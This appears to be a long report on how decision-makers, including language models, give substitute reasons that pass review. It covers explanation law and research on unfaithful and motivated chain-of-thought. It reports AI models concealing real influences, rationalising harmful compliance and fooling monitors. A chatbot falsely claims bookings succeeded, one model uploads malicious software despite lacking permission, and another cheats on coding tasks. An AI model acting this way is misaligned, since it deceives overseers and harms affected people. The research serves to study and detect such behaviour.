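Organisations can drift into giving substitute reasons without any manager planning it. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many rules, offices and procedures because outsiders regard them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. When an official procedure gets in the way, the organisation keeps it on paper and lets staff do the job differently. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It lasts as long as people trust each other and avoid close inspection, which might reveal the difference between the official procedure and what staff do.

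A bank could decouple its lending policy from its actual lending without anybody lying. The compliance department writes the policy that regulators expect, loan officers lend much as they always have, and a clerk who may never have spoken to the deciding officer picks a reason for each rejection from the approved list. Meyer and Rowan's paper is theoretical, so it explains how this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

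Tetlock and Mellers (2011), citing Meyer and Rowan, warn in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that process accountability in intelligence agencies can turn into "Potemkin-village facades". They list the standards in a 2007 directive for US intelligence analysts, which include describing how reliable the sources are, expressing uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing logically. A supervisor can check most of these by reading the finished report. An analyst who started from the conclusion could therefore meet them, and the supervisor would be judging a stated reason while believing she had reviewed the process.

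People can also game measures of results. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers delivered steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and paying in advance for services, at a cost to the company.

Lawyers now encourage companies that use AI to keep records for future disputes. Creel and Rynarzewska write in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* that "the paper trail is the defense." They recommend real audits as well as records, and warn that concerns a company ignored will surface in court. The advice is reasonable, but a company that writes its records for a future judge has a motive to write what that judge will accept.

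Some of the most useful records may also stay private. Epstein Becker Green (2026) reports that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, a magistrate judge held in May 2026 that some of the bias-testing data Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction may be privileged. The applicants can still obtain the underlying data on how the tools performed and run their own tests.

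### What explanation laws check

The imaginary refugee rejected by a bank's model could ask for an explanation under several laws. None of the four below requires anyone to check that the explanation gives the real reason before she receives it.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons, at least on request. The official commentary on its implementing regulation says these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but it accepts more than one way of choosing them from a credit score. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and neither tests whether changing a factor would change the decision. Examiners can compare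 a sample of notices with a lender's files, and applicants can sue, but an applicant who receives a believable reason has little cause to sue.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), which remains binding. After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The court held that the company responsible for the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough. That would be a counterfactual test, but the company would choose which factors to include. If the company claims that the information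 is a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which may then see how the system works, but only after a dispute and mainly to decide how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone the Act's main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. The postponed rules include the definition of a high-risk system, so people probably can't use Article 86 before then. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and the GDPR does for many automated credit decisions. Regulators can investigate complaints, but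 Article 86 doesn't make anyone responsible for testing explanations.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which never took effect, would have come closer to process-based accountability by requiring companies to assess the risks of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and in May the governor signed a replacement that drops the risk-management programmes and annual assessments, according to Epstein Becker Green. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

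Under the new Colorado law, a company has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the decision and the automated system's role in it. According to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189*, the company must also explain how to request more information, such as the sources of the personal data. A company can describe the system's role without giving the reason for the decision. For example, "Our software scored your application and we relied on the score" doesn't explain why the score was low. The state attorney general has until 1 January to adopt rules that clarify the requirement, and those rules may require more detail.

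The rejected applicant can also correct errors in her data and ask for human review, though only as far as commercially reasonable, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the system, National Law Review reports. These measures could help an applicant whose file contains a mistake. But if the file is accurate and the debt is high, a reviewer who reads it will probably uphold the rejection.

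Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado law, and must first give a company 60 days to fix the violation. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. The promise also means that a company may face little penalty the first time its explanation turns out to be a substitute for the real reason.

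### Whether a justifiable decision is good enough

One response is that these laws needn't require real reasons. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people affected by automated decisions are owed a justification rather than an account of what caused the decision, and that a justification requires good normative reasons. They think companies cannot explain large models faithfully, and that people lose trust when an explanation turns out to be wrong. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol because of the testing and the institutions behind it, although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Likewise, an appeal court reviews a trial judge's written reasons without asking whether her past as a prosecutor makes her favour the police.

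In their main example, an algorithm places a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. They want people, not software, to justify his position by considering matters such as how much he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and whether the system treats patients fairly. They concede that decision-makers can give false justifications. But a written justification still gives critics something to challenge.

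This is a stronger position than approving any acceptable reason, because Babic and colleagues would also look at results across many patients. If a rule of treating the sickest first led a hospital to refuse Black patients four times as often as white ones, they would want to know why. The cause might be that the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients, which the reason given for any one patient's case would not reveal.

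Their own examples also show why causes matter. They imagine an organ-allocation algorithm that weighs all the right factors but also penalises patients who drive red sports cars. They write that anyone who learned about the penalty would stop trusting the algorithm, which they take to show that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust in it. But if nobody knew about the penalty, a patient who lost a place because of it could still receive a respectable justification based on age and chances of survival, and would go on trusting an algorithm that didn't deserve it. Similarly, they accept that an appeal court should care if a trial judge took a bribe, even if the written opinion is sound. They call this an extreme exception, but the court should care about the bribe because the judge's real reason matters.

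Their practical objection is stronger, because investigating how someone reached a decision takes far more time than reading the explanation, and reviewers can't do it for every loan. But they can check every decision quickly and investigate a sample thoroughly. If an investigation exposes a substitute reason 80% of the time, the panel would have to investigate about 23% of decisions to remove the manager's incentive to give one. If the penalty were ten times as large, just over 3% would be enough. Very heavy penalties have a drawback, though, because they would also fall on the honest people whom investigators sometimes wrongly accuse.

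Babic and colleagues suggest that for many decisions, people should receive a justification only if they apply for one, much as they would file an appeal. But reviewers who investigate only when someone complains will miss many substitute reasons, because people are less likely to complain when the reason they were given is convincing. Reviewers therefore need to pick at least some cases at random.

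### Unreviewed and new cases

A reviewer who approves a reason usually assumes that the model will also apply it in cases nobody reviews. But if the refugee's background caused her rejection, the bank's model will also reject refugees in unreviewed cases, such as small loans that the bank doesn't check. Approvals can hide the problem too, because laws that require reasons for refusals don't require the bank to explain why it approved someone with the same debt and no refugee background.

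New cases can separate two reasons that coincided in the old ones. Suppose a model rejects applicants for being refugees but cites their debt. If every refugee in last year's reviewed files was also heavily in debt, both reasons predict the same rejections and the explanations look perfect. When a refugee with hardly any debt applies, the model will still reject her, although its stated reason implies that it should approve her. A manager who relied on that reason would wrongly predict an approval, and reading last year's explanations would not have prevented the mistake.

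A defender of justifiability could reply that the bank should review the new decision too, and reverse it if the model can't justify it. That works if the lending policy is precise, but a policy that leaves room for judgment would probably let the model cite either her short credit history or her recent change of job. Norton and his colleagues found the same flexibility in their hiring experiment.

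A justification is enough when the standards permit only one answer and someone checks every case. Mathematicians accept a valid proof without asking how its author found it, because its validity doesn't depend on the author's motives. Lending policies are rarely that strict. If a bank could defend either approving or rejecting an applicant, a good reason for rejection doesn't explain why the bank rejected the applicant.

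## How training teaches a model to give reasons that pass review

Suppose the bank trains its own model to decide on loan applications and explain each decision. The bank has thousands of old files recording its loan officers' decisions, and a reviewer (a person or another model) who rates the explanations. Training can turn the reviewer's slight preference into a habit in the model, even if nobody at the bank wants that and without any planning by the model.

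### A reward that ignores the real reason

The bank gives each output a reward

R = r(decision) + λq(reason).

Here r is the score for the decision, q is the reviewer's rating of the stated reason, and λ (lambda) is the weight the bank gives that rating. No term depends on whether the stated reason produced the decision. Two identical explanations get the same rating even if debt caused one rejection and the applicant's refugee background caused the other.

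Suppose r measures agreement with the officers' past decisions, and some of the officers were biased against refugees. A model that uses applicants' refugee background agrees with the officers 80% of the time, compared with 76% for a model that ignores it. The reviewer gives an average score of 0.90 to explanations that cite debt or credit history, and 0.85 to those that cite refugee background as a factor.

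| What the model does | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the background and admits it | 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 1.225 | 1.65 |
| Uses the background and gives another reason | 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 1.250 | 1.70 |
| Ignores the background | 0.76 | 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 1.210 | 1.66 |

Using the background and citing something else earns the most at every positive λ. It beats ignoring the background by 0.04 whatever λ is, because the reviewer rates those two explanations equally. It beats using the background and admitting it by 0.05λ, so a bank that raises λ to give explanations more weight widens that gap. Above λ = 0.8, admission earns the least. A stricter panel had a similar effect on the manager who hired her nephew.

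Training can magnify a reward difference as small as 0.025. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. Under the standard form of that penalty, the best possible model's odds of producing one output rather than another are the original odds multiplied by e^(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.01, the multiplier is e^2.5, or about 12. A model that at first admitted the background as often as it concealed it would end up concealing it about 12 times for every admission.

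When λ is zero, admitting and concealing the use of the background both score 0.80. Training then pushes the model to use the background but puts no direct pressure on what the model writes about doing so. The explanation depends on what the model learned earlier, including from human writing, and on side effects of learning to make the decision.

The bank could remove the biased decisions from its files, which would remove the 0.04 that makes the background worth using. It could also add a term that depends on the real reason, as training methods that reward accurate reasons try to do. With λ = 0.5, an expected penalty of more than 0.025 for hiding the use of the background would make admitting it the best option.

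### What reward models prefer

Those numbers are invented, but Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, found the same ordering in a real reward model, a network that scores outputs in place of human raters. They gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. The model's accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the correct solution in the book than with an unrelated one, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the solutions differed by only 1.6 points. The reward model scored correct answers above wrong ones, but gave correct answers lower scores if they admitted using the book.

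Ferreira and his colleagues then had the model write 16 answers to each problem and used the reward model to pick one. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy without the solution rose too, and the gap between the two conditions narrowed from 18.8 points to 15.0, so the extra accuracy doesn't mean more copying. But the test does show that picking answers by reward didn't lead to more admissions of copying.

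In a second test, the model had to fill in "his" or "her" in sentences about people with various jobs, without relying on stereotypes. The share of explanations that concealed the job title's influence rose from 13.7% to 20.8% after training on one reward model's preferences, but barely changed, at 13.2%, after training on another's. So the effect depends on what the reward model penalizes, as the formula implies.

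Grading each reasoning step separately doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that learn to write "convincing but disconnected" steps, which a reward model rates as sound even though they have no bearing on the final answer.

### When nobody grades the reasoning

Developers often reward only the final answer and don't grade the chain of thought, so λ is zero for that text. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on some puzzle tasks, cutting short the reasoning of a model trained this way left its answers essentially unchanged. Models could solve many of the puzzles without writing any reasoning, so training could raise accuracy without shaping the text.

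Even when training doesn't grade a model's reasoning, the reasoning can become an argument for whatever training rewarded, as Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. In one, the model received harmful requests and earned more reward the more fully it complied. In the other four, it advised people on a choice, and each setting rewarded a different recommendation: the safe option, the risky option, the smaller payoff now or the larger payoff later. For each prompt the model wrote 16 responses, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one and away from the lowest. The reward depended only on the answer, apart from a penalty for bad formatting.

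After each of ten rounds of training, Howe and Carroll tested the model on about 60 new prompts per setting. Unlike in training, the instructions included a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite of what training had rewarded. For example, a model trained to recommend the immediate payoff was now told to favour long-term benefit.

In all five settings, the models followed the principles less as training went on, and in their reasoning they increasingly reinterpreted the principles to fit the trained behaviour. In one chain of thought, a model defended writing a racist essay by saying it would "get people angry, thus raising awareness". In another, a model recommended taking a payoff immediately and dismissed the larger, later one by saying "I may not even need it in a year".

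The most telling comparison is between the models trained to prefer safe options and those trained to prefer risky ones. Given the same kind of problem, each produced arguments for the kind of option its training had rewarded, so the merits of the options can't explain the difference.

To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score each chain of thought from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two researchers also scored 50 examples by hand, matching the model's score in 27 cases and coming within one point in 46. When they reduced the scale to two categories, Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good agreement, but the only human rater knew the hypothesis, and all 50 examples came from one setting.

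The design also encourages rationalisation, because the instructions in the four advice settings told the model to say what it thought was the right answer before it worked through the principles. Howe and Carroll therefore ran a version without that step. The models complied more on average, but in most settings compliance still fell over training and motivated reasoning still rose, though less smoothly. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so some of the differences between settings may be due to chance.

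### Reasoning that persuades a monitor

Developers use monitors, which are models that read another model's output and flag problems. Howe and Carroll used the original Llama 3 8B Instruct as a monitor and asked it whether each response followed the constitution. They showed it every response twice, once with only the final answer and once with both the reasoning and the answer. They counted how often the monitor caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning.

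The count rose over training in every setting. Part of the rise may reflect the growing number of violations, which gave the monitor more chances to wrongly excuse one. But in every case counted, a reviewer did worse with more information.

When Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, the reasoning fooled it in no more than 2 of 60 cases, however long training lasted. A stronger monitor largely solved the problem in these settings. But stronger monitors cost more, and companies prefer small ones that can check everything quickly. Having the small monitor refer doubtful cases to a larger one doesn't help much, because the small monitor doesn't flag the reasoning that fools it.

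Howe and Carroll stress that motivated reasoning differs from unfaithful reasoning, since a model can accurately report reasoning that was biased towards one answer from the start. The model that chose the immediate payoff may really have considered that the later one might not be needed, and its answer may have depended on that thought. The text would then accurately record biased reasoning, but a monitor reading it could still wrongly conclude that the model had followed its principles.

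The same thing can happen with the bank's model. Its reasoning might examine a refugee's debts, count them against the applicant and lead to a rejection, with every step affecting the result. The text wouldn't show that the model judges debts less harshly when the applicant was born locally. Norton and his colleagues found this pattern in people, who gave more weight to whichever credential the man had. Deleting the debt from the file would confirm only that the debt mattered. To find the bias, the bank has to change the applicant's background and see whether the model still counts the same debt against the applicant.

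### Earlier and later experiments

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had seen this effect a year earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), and called it "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). They trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users. In one experiment, 10% of the users were gullible and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The chatbot learned to encourage these habits in the gullible users while giving the others sensible advice.

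The researchers then let the chatbot reason privately before replying, which it had not done during training. They gave it two versions of the same user, identical except for the traits that marked one as gullible. The chatbot advised the two differently, so those traits were a real reason for its advice. But its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. When asked to justify its reply afterward instead, the chatbot again described the harmful advice as harmless. This evidence is qualitative, and Williams and his colleagues caution that such text may not reflect the model's actual process. They suggest that the chatbot reused in its private reasoning the justifications it had learned to give users. If so, setting λ to zero for private reasoning offers limited protection when users reward the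 same arguments in the replies.

The same work contains an example of a substitute reason. A travel-booking chatbot met an error in its booking tool, and because users disliked hearing about errors, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying, but it learned to talk users out of the trip by raising concerns that weren't its real reason, even if they were true. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

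Howe and Carroll put the conflicting principles in the prompt, but developers also train principles into their models. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested trained-in principles using the model gpt-oss-20b. They first trained it to follow five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. Then they rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through this second stage, the models trained on the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests rewritten this way, compared with 82% for the original model after the same amount of second-stage training. By the end, the two rates were about equal.

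The models with the extra rules reasoned differently, however, arguing before 92% of their harmful answers that the rules didn't apply. One described a shiv, a makeshift knife, as "just a small weapon", and another excused helping with stolen credit cards because the crime was non-lethal. The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary mathematics problem. So teaching the rules delayed the harmful behaviour without preventing it, and gave the models rules to find exceptions to. Explaining the purpose of the rules made no clear difference.

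The 92% can also be read more hopefully, because a model that argues its rules away in writing leaves evidence that a monitor could use to alert developers during training. In a second, less encouraging experiment, Khursheed and his colleagues trained models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. On one set of test problems, monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with the extra rules than by the original model. The models with the extra rules seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

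### Rationales written backwards from known answers

A model can also learn substitute reasons by imitation, even if nobody grades its reasons. The bank's old files contain decisions but little reasoning, so the bank could give a second model each application and its outcome, ask for reasoning that leads to that outcome, and train its own model on the results. Given a refugee's file marked "reject", the second model may justify the rejection by citing the debt. The bank's model would then learn to reproduce the officers' rejections while giving debt as the reason.

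Developers use this method because they have many questions with known answers but little good written reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, examined how the method affects the reasoning. The writer model sees the answer, but the student model trained on its text will have to reason without the answer, so the text prepares the student less well the more it depends on the answer.

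They measured that dependence in three ways. The first is overlap, the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. The second is steering, or how much seeing the answer reduces the writer's uncertainty about each next token. If H stands for that uncertainty (entropy), steering is the average over all tokens of

H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far).

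The third is recoverability, which is how much easier it is for a model to predict the answer after reading the reasoning. Some recoverability is desirable, since good reasoning should lead to its conclusion, but a very high score suggests that the text simply contains the answer. The scores in the table are rescaled, and higher numbers mean more dependence.

| How the writer model worked | Overlap | Steering | Recoverability |
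|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Given a stronger form of that instruction | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Wrote an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the writer to conceal the answer slightly reduced the visible overlap between the text and the answer, but increased the answer's influence on the writing. Peng and his colleagues compare this to asking people not to think of a white bear, because a writer has to keep track of an answer to avoid revealing it. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't look inside the model to test it. A reviewer who searched the text for signs of the answer would prefer the concealed version, even though the answer had influenced it more.

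Students trained on ordinary backward reasoning did badly on hard, unfamiliar problems. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 70.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, before this training and 33.3% after it. Part of that drop came from the training questions, which contained little mathematics at that level, rather than from the writer seeing the answers. A fairer comparison is with the same model trained on reasoning that the writer outlined first, listing the kinds of step needed, such as planning or checking, without giving any results. That student scored 40.0%, or 44.2% when the researchers had also trained the writer to produce such outlines. The competition has only 30 problems, so the best version solved about three more than the student trained on ordinary backward reasoning, and it still scored far below the model before training.

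Peng and his colleagues measured how well the students performed, not whether the students' own explanations were faithful. We can therefore only infer that students pick up the habit of justifying an answer they have already settled on. The inference is reasonable because they learn by imitating text written that way.

### From small models to large ones

The models trained and then tested in the controlled experiments described here had at most 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest current models have. Several of the experiments also rewarded bad behaviour far more consistently than a developer would. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading company would train only on data that conflicts with its own principles, and ask whether a model would behave badly 5% of the time if 5% of the data were bad. Khursheed and his colleagues say they can't claim that their results scale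 to much larger models.

Most evidence from large models comes from what developers noticed in their own training, which was not designed to isolate causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to pile on disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. This is good evidence that grading shapes what a large model writes for its readers, although notes and disclaimers are not false reasons.

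Developers can't reliably remove bad reasoning by penalising it in the chain of thought, because a model can learn to stop writing it down while still behaving the same way. For this reason, Anthropic tries not to base rewards on chains of thought, but it found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its training runs.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. The investigators edited the evidence at points in the record and reran the model from there. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not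 meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. The belief it kept stating therefore affected its actions less than its reasoning implied. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were also much more likely to recognise a real system.

The reasoning also persuaded a monitor that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a large model. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. This makes the result from Howe and Carroll's larger monitor less reassuring. One likely difference is that their monitor was given the principles and the answer, whereas Anthropic's had to work out whether the systems were real, and the reasoning it read was wrong about that. But hiding the reasoning from monitors wouldn't always help. In another of the incidents, the monitor would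 probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it had caused.

It is uncertain whether training rewarded this kind of reasoning in Claude. Anthropic searched its training records for milder cases, in which a model recognised a constraint and then justified breaking it. These appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes, and the model most often argued that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. The rate did not rise over training, so Anthropic concluded that its training tasks probably don't reward the habit directly, and it found no single root cause. This is a reason not to assume that large models simply repeat the pattern in the small ones. But the flat rate is weak evidence, because a model that learned to break a constraint without mentioning it would no longer be counted.

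Anthropic found that training could reduce biased reasoning. It took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and trained it further on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks on which the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. A model grader read what the models wrote and did in simulated tests, then scored the severity of biased reasoning from 1 to 10. The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

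## How often models leave out what changed their answer

The training experiments show how a model can learn to leave out a real reason for its answer. To measure how often existing models do this, researchers create cases in which they already know a real reason. In a planted-hint test, they add a hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it.

### How the planted-hint test works

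Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to their prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations did not mention it. A typical version now goes like this:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, say B.
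2. The researcher asks again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, the researcher counts the hint as having changed the answer.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The result is the share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Step 3 is a counterfactual test, but a model may also switch from B to C by chance, because its answers vary from run to run. One correction uses the switches that the hint can't explain. Suppose that on 100 questions with four options each, the model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to one of the two remaining options 10 times. If random switches spread evenly, each remaining option received 5, and about 5 of the 30 switches to the hinted option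 would have happened anyway. That leaves 25 for the hint to explain. If 10 responses mention it, the corrected rate is 10/25, or 40%, instead of 10/30. In general, with n options, the corrected rate is

raw rate ÷ [1 − q / ((n − 2)p)],

where p is the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option and q is the share on which it switches to any other.

The correction works badly when the hint is right. Models that get a question wrong often get it right on a second attempt, so random switches often land on the hinted option. Without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself on about 15% of the questions it had missed, and Claude Opus 4.1 on about 31%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by giving only wrong hints, on questions the model first answered correctly, and by asking for open-ended answers, so that a model is unlikely to match the hint by guessing.

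### The 2025 benchmark

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the hints involved something improper, such as unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned them 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that omitted the hints were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space.

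Chen and colleagues expected training on hard problems to make a model mention hints more often, since a model that relies more on its written reasoning might write down more of what it uses. They trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics and programming problems and rewarded it for correct answers. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

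In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans suggest a reason for such gains. A model that writes about the professor's opinion can weigh it against other evidence, which may lead to a better answer. Training that rewards only the answer can therefore encourage the model to discuss the hint, whereas a reward model that grades the text might score simpler text higher.

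In another experiment, Chen and colleagues removed this incentive by giving wrong hints and always rewarding the model for choosing the hinted answers. The model learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

### Newer models and different judges

Those figures describe two models from early 2025. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open models, with 498 questions, in which every hint was wrong. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7% of the time. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size.

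Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier 39%. His hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge may have been more lenient. The 74.8% came from using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. When Young instead used a keyword search that referred unclear cases to a panel of three other models, the rate was 94.8%. The choice of method also changed which hints models seemed least likely to acknowledge.

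| What the hint was | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer in the grading key | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models acknowledge following the professor more often than any other influence when measured by the keyword search, but less often than almost any other when measured by the Sonnet judge. The keyword search counts any mention of what the professor believes, while the Sonnet judge checked whether the reasoning depended on it.

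In 2026 other researchers repeated the test of Chen and colleagues on thirty models. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that its newer models rarely followed such hints, which made the test uninformative for them. The researchers found that these newer models followed hints less often than the older ones had, but that all thirty models still followed some wrong hints. They could not reproduce the original figures for R1, which followed wrong hints much less often than before and seemed to acknowledge them far more often. Part of the difference in acknowledgement came from the model used as judge. When the researchers used the older Claude 3 Opus instead of Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the same responses, they measured much less acknowledgement, close to the original figure.

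In some of these disagreements, either judgment is defensible. One R1 response worked through a contract law question and included a remark that the metadata confirmed its conclusion. One judge decided that the answer depended on the metadata, and the other decided that it did not.

All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap fell to 19 points when the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. An earlier study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, found a larger gap with logic puzzles, where R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is probably because a model's reasoning has to address a wrong hint that conflicts with its own working, but can leave out a right hint that agrees with it. If so, tests that use only wrong hints overstate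 how often models disclose influences that agree with their other reasons. A refugee's background would be such an influence if the bank's model could also cite her debts.

Acknowledgment rates also differed by developer. The open models were the most likely to acknowledge the hints they followed. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so fairly often, but its GPT-5.6 models rarely did. But OpenAI, Google and, for its newest models, Anthropic show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning. A summary can leave out a hint that the full text mentions, so outside researchers can't tell whether a low rate comes from the model or from the summary.

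### Reasoning that the user doesn't see

A rejected loan applicant would normally see only the final explanation, not the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the reasoning and the final answers of the same 12 models separately for words connected with the hint. In the 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint, it mentioned the hint in both places 32.4% of the time, only in the reasoning 55.4%, only in the answer 0.5%, and in neither 11.8%. The models varied widely. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but never in its answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it only in its reasoning in 19.6% of cases.

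The 55.4% includes answers that gave no reasons, so it is not a rate of false explanations. Most of the models that often omitted the hint answered with only a letter, which is a natural response to an instruction to select one answer. Keyword matching is also crude, because words such as "source" and "evaluation" can appear in text unrelated to the hint, especially when the reasoning is long.

Young also read more than 60 cases closely and found some in which the answer gave a false reason. One question asked about diabetic patients with urinary catheters. R1's reasoning included the fact that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B, but R1 followed the hint to D. Its answer justified D on the grounds that diabetic patients produce dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to block the catheter. This justification appeared nowhere in the reasoning. Overall, R1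 was among the models that were more open about using hints. Young doesn't estimate how often answers give false reasons.

A reviewer who can read the reasoning will therefore catch many influences that the answer omits. But in about one in eight cases, Young's search found no trace of the hint in either the reasoning or the answer.

### Ordering a model to disclose

One remedy is to tell models to report anything that might influence them. Mehta (2026) tested this on 11 models in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, using hints that always pointed to wrong answers. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of responses. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8%). Ordering them to check for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, although it was only 85% to 90% in a follow-up with more kinds of hint.

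When models were told to look for hints, they reported one in 68.2% of 220 trials where the question contained none. In another comparison, the instruction cut accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the wrong hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Telling a model to look for hints may make it give hints more weight.

The 20.7% covers every response to a question with a hint, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, and so had no influence to report. Across the two conditions without the order, the models followed the hint and failed to mention it in 382 of 3,819 trials, or 10%. Mehta also detected admissions by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", without checking the results by hand. This search would probably have counted "I notice no hints" as an admission, so both the 100% and the 68.2% may be too high.

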